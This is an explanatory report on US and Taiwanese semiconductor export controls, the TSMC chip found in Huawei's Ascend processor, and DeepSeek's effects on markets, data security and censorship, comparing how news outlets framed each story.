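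The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control certain chips made abroad if the factory uses American technology, software or equipment, as every advanced chip plant does.

Searches found no articles by Business Next, TechNews or iThome on the export controls, the Huawei case, Taiwan's own blacklist or the Chinese model DeepSeek. It is therefore unknown whether the three outlets gave the security reasons for these measures or only the effect on orders and share prices. Other newsrooms, several of them in Taipei, reported on all four subjects and differed on this point.

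### The controls of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy and make certain advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave a military reason for the controls. Digitimes, a Taiwanese electronics trade newspaper, carried a fuller explanation from Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export controls, who said that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030" and was using its computing power to watch its citizens and modernise its forces.

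In her statement, Kendler linked chips directly to AI, but the danger she described was the Chinese government's use of AI that worked as intended. Someone worried about losing control of AI might also want fewer chips in circulation, but in every country, including the United States.

Within a day, Taipei Times' *US chip ban to hurt TSMC, Korean plants in China* covered the commercial effects of the rules. It opened with a warning from the research firm TrendForce that they could hurt TSMC and the Chinese plants of South Korean chipmakers. The first paragraph did not explain why the American government was prepared to accept these companies' possible loss of sales.

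The 2022 rule had a loophole because it covered a processor only if the chip reached two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 against a limit of 4,800, and it exchanges 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. Nvidia then made two chips that China could buy. The A800 had the same computing power as the A100 but a slower link of 400 gigabytes a second, and the later H800 was a slowed version of Nvidia's next processor.

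The revision of October 17, 2023, dropped the link-speed test, so both chips became restricted. This time the Taipei Times (2023) stated the military purpose in its opening sentence. It also reported that Washington had blacklisted Moore Threads and Biren, two Chinese chip designers founded by former Nvidia employees. The title of the official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), likewise omits the commercial effect and presents the rules as an update to the previous year's controls.

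### TSMC silicon in a Huawei processor

American rules forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in September 2020. Four years later, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, then regarded as the best AI processor from any Chinese company, and found a chip made by TSMC. The Japan Times (2024) reported on October 23, citing an anonymous source, that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department.

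TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer suspected of being an intermediary, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024). Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in Huawei's Ascend, but it denied doing business with Huawei. The item is a compiled report whose facts come from Reuters and its two unnamed sources, and TrendForce acknowledges this in the first sentence.

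A contract chipmaker knows what it is making and who is paying, but it relies on the customer to say where the finished chips will go. The US Commerce Department first responded to this problem with a letter ordering TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips of 7 nanometres or less, a measure of how advanced the manufacturing process is. The order took effect on November 11. Heise's *USA bans TSMC from exporting AI chips to China* explained that this was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company without first writing a general rule.

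The general rule, issued on January 15, 2025, required chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung to check their customers more closely, and to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI processor unless an approved designer or packaging firm showed otherwise. The Taipei Times (2025) described the measures as an attempt to keep chips made by TSMC and others out of China, and cited the diversion to Huawei as proof that the existing controls let chips through. It also reported sanctions on 16 Chinese companies that Washington accused of acting for Beijing. The security reason and the business consequence are hard to separate in this story, because TSMC's own sales staff now had to look for hidden military or state customers.

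### Taiwan's exemption from the worldwide rule

Two days before the customer checks, the Biden administration had announced the AI diffusion rule, a much wider system that sorted countries into three tiers. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea remained cut off, most other countries faced a cap on AI chip imports, and 18 partners had no cap. Taiwan News led with Taiwan's place among the 18. Taiwan's government said the exemption should "give confidence" in its own controls and its respect for the law, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says exclusion from US curbs on AI tech should ‘give confidence’* (2025).

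The exemption helped Taiwan only as a buyer. TSMC's income depends on buyers everywhere, so a cap on imports in most of the world could reduce demand for the processors it makes.

The rule also went beyond hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) listed controls on the weights of certain closed AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would need them to run a copy. The White House defended the rule partly by arguing that powerful AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. Of all the American measures, this one came closest to treating advanced AI as dangerous in itself, though the fear was still that the wrong people would use it.

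The rule never took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and offended countries outside the top tier. The controls on China stayed, and on the same day the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend processors could break American export law.

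### Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC

A month later, on June 10, 2025, the economics ministry's trade office acted under Taiwan's own law and published an updated list of restricted foreign entities. Taiwanese firms need a permit to send controlled high-tech goods to anyone on the list. The 601 additions included Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) gives the publication date and notes that the official statement followed only on June 15. Bloomberg had already reported the change by then.

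Focus Taiwan (2025), the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported two explanations for the export controls on Huawei and SMIC. Bloomberg's was that Taiwan wanted to limit the companies' ability to develop AI chips, while the ministry cited national security more generally. AFP led with the pressure on Beijing. TrendForce also gave the security reason in *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025), but used its headline to tell investors that local technology firms expected little impact because they had already pulled back.

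That was probably right about revenue. The listing mattered more legally, because a Taiwanese supplier that ignored it would now have to answer to Taiwan as well as Washington. The Control Yuan's *調查報告*, an inquiry by Taiwan's government watchdog, explains why such suppliers had become a political problem. Bloomberg had reported in October 2023 that four Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip plants. The Control Yuan noted that chips are also used in missiles and that China's military threat to Taiwan is growing. It also warned that much of Taiwan's chip technology came from the United States, and that Washington might retaliate if it concluded that Taiwan was helping China. So when Taiwanese officials cite "national security" as the reason for an export rule, they may mean Chinese weapons, American retaliation or both.

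### DeepSeek as three stories

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that performed close to the best American ones and seemed to cost far less. Newsrooms could report it as a shock to the chip market, a leak of data to China or a case of censorship, but few reports gave equal space to all three.

Fortune (2025) opened with the market reaction. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, wiping out roughly $600 billion in market value. TSMC's American-listed shares fell more than 15 percent by Fortune's account, though others put the fall at 13 percent. Investors had assumed that better AI would always need more chips, but DeepSeek said it had developed its model in two months for under $6 million, a few percent of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on its own. DeepSeek's engineers calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of processor time by an assumed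 rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the machines.

Taipei's stock exchange was closed for the Lunar New Year and didn't react until February 3, when the main index lost 830.7 points, about 3.5 percent. In the investment magazine 理財周刊, the columnist Hung Pao-shan (洪寶山) reported that TSMC fell 5.73 percent and the server makers Quanta and Wiwynn almost 10 percent. Asus and Acer, better known for personal computers, rose. This fits the idea that cheap models would shift demand from data centres to ordinary machines. But President Trump had announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over the weekend, and share prices fell in much of Asia that day, so DeepSeek can't account for the whole drop.

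Hung also compared American policy to the legendary Gun, who tried to stop China's floods by damming them and failed, and argued that China had used the sanctions as a training ground. But DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, slowed-down processors that China could buy legally until October 2023. Its success is better evidence of how that loophole weakened the controls than of what tight controls can or cannot do. Hung has a point about the training ground, because DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into working around the slow links between chips.

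Coverage of DeepSeek turned to data security on January 31, while the stock exchange was still closed, when the Ministry of Digital Affairs said government departments should not use the service. The Taipei Times (2025) opened its report with that instruction and the ministry's reason, which was that DeepSeek was a Chinese product that sent data across borders and could leak it. The ministry's *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* extended the warning to operators of critical infrastructure, although it "advised" them to "restrict" use, which is softer wording than its title. Premier Cho Jung-tai removed the ambiguity on February 3, the day the stock market fell, when he said all government agencies would have to stop using DeepSeek, as Garcia (2025) reported in *All agencies prohibited from using DeepSeek*.

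A week later the ministry was keeping the ban but planning to evaluate the model, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). The two decisions are compatible because the leak the ministry feared comes from the app and the online service. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so an evaluator could run it on a computer in Taipei without sending any data to China.

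Running DeepSeek's model locally does not solve the third problem, political bias. Hong Kong Free Press tested the chatbot with questions about Taiwan's status and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and found that its answers echoed Beijing's position. Global Voices republished the results in *Let's talk about something else* (2025), under a headline that mentioned censorship. Academia Sinica's chatbot had given similar answers by accident, whereas Chinese regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. Some of DeepSeek's bias is in the model's weights, so a Taiwanese company that downloads the model to protect its data may still pass Beijing's view of Taiwan on to its customers.

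### State programmes that pair chips with AI

Taiwan's government also wants to build on its position in chips. On September 20, 2023, the NSTC approved a programme to make Taiwan an international centre of chip design within ten years and to combine chips with generative AI across its industries. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *晶片驅動臺灣產業創新* (2025), a plan under that programme for 2025 to 2028, acknowledges that Taiwan leads the world in making chips but uses AI little. Only 12.3 percent of its manufacturers had adopted AI in 2023, and the plan's target is 50 percent.

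The plan's introduction describes AI as moving towards artificial general intelligence, a system able to do many kinds of intellectual work, then gives figures on users and market growth. It lists leaks of private data, bias, misjudgement, forgery and fraud as risks, but does not discuss whether people could control artificial general intelligence.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs offers local companies little computing hardware, given how much of it Taiwan makes. Since 2024 companies have been able to apply for free time on 32 Nvidia H100 and 8 AMD MI300X processors, and by July 2025, 182 companies had used them to develop at least 206 models, according to the ministry's *業務概況報告* (2025). DeepSeek's 2.788 million processor hours would take about eight years on all 40 chips. The pool is useful for adapting models that others have trained, so Taiwanese developers will often start from an American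 or Chinese one. To help offset this disadvantage, the ministry is also collecting government reports and publications in traditional Chinese as training text. These should help a model with Taiwan's laws and institutions, but they are less useful for teaching it how people in Taiwan talk.
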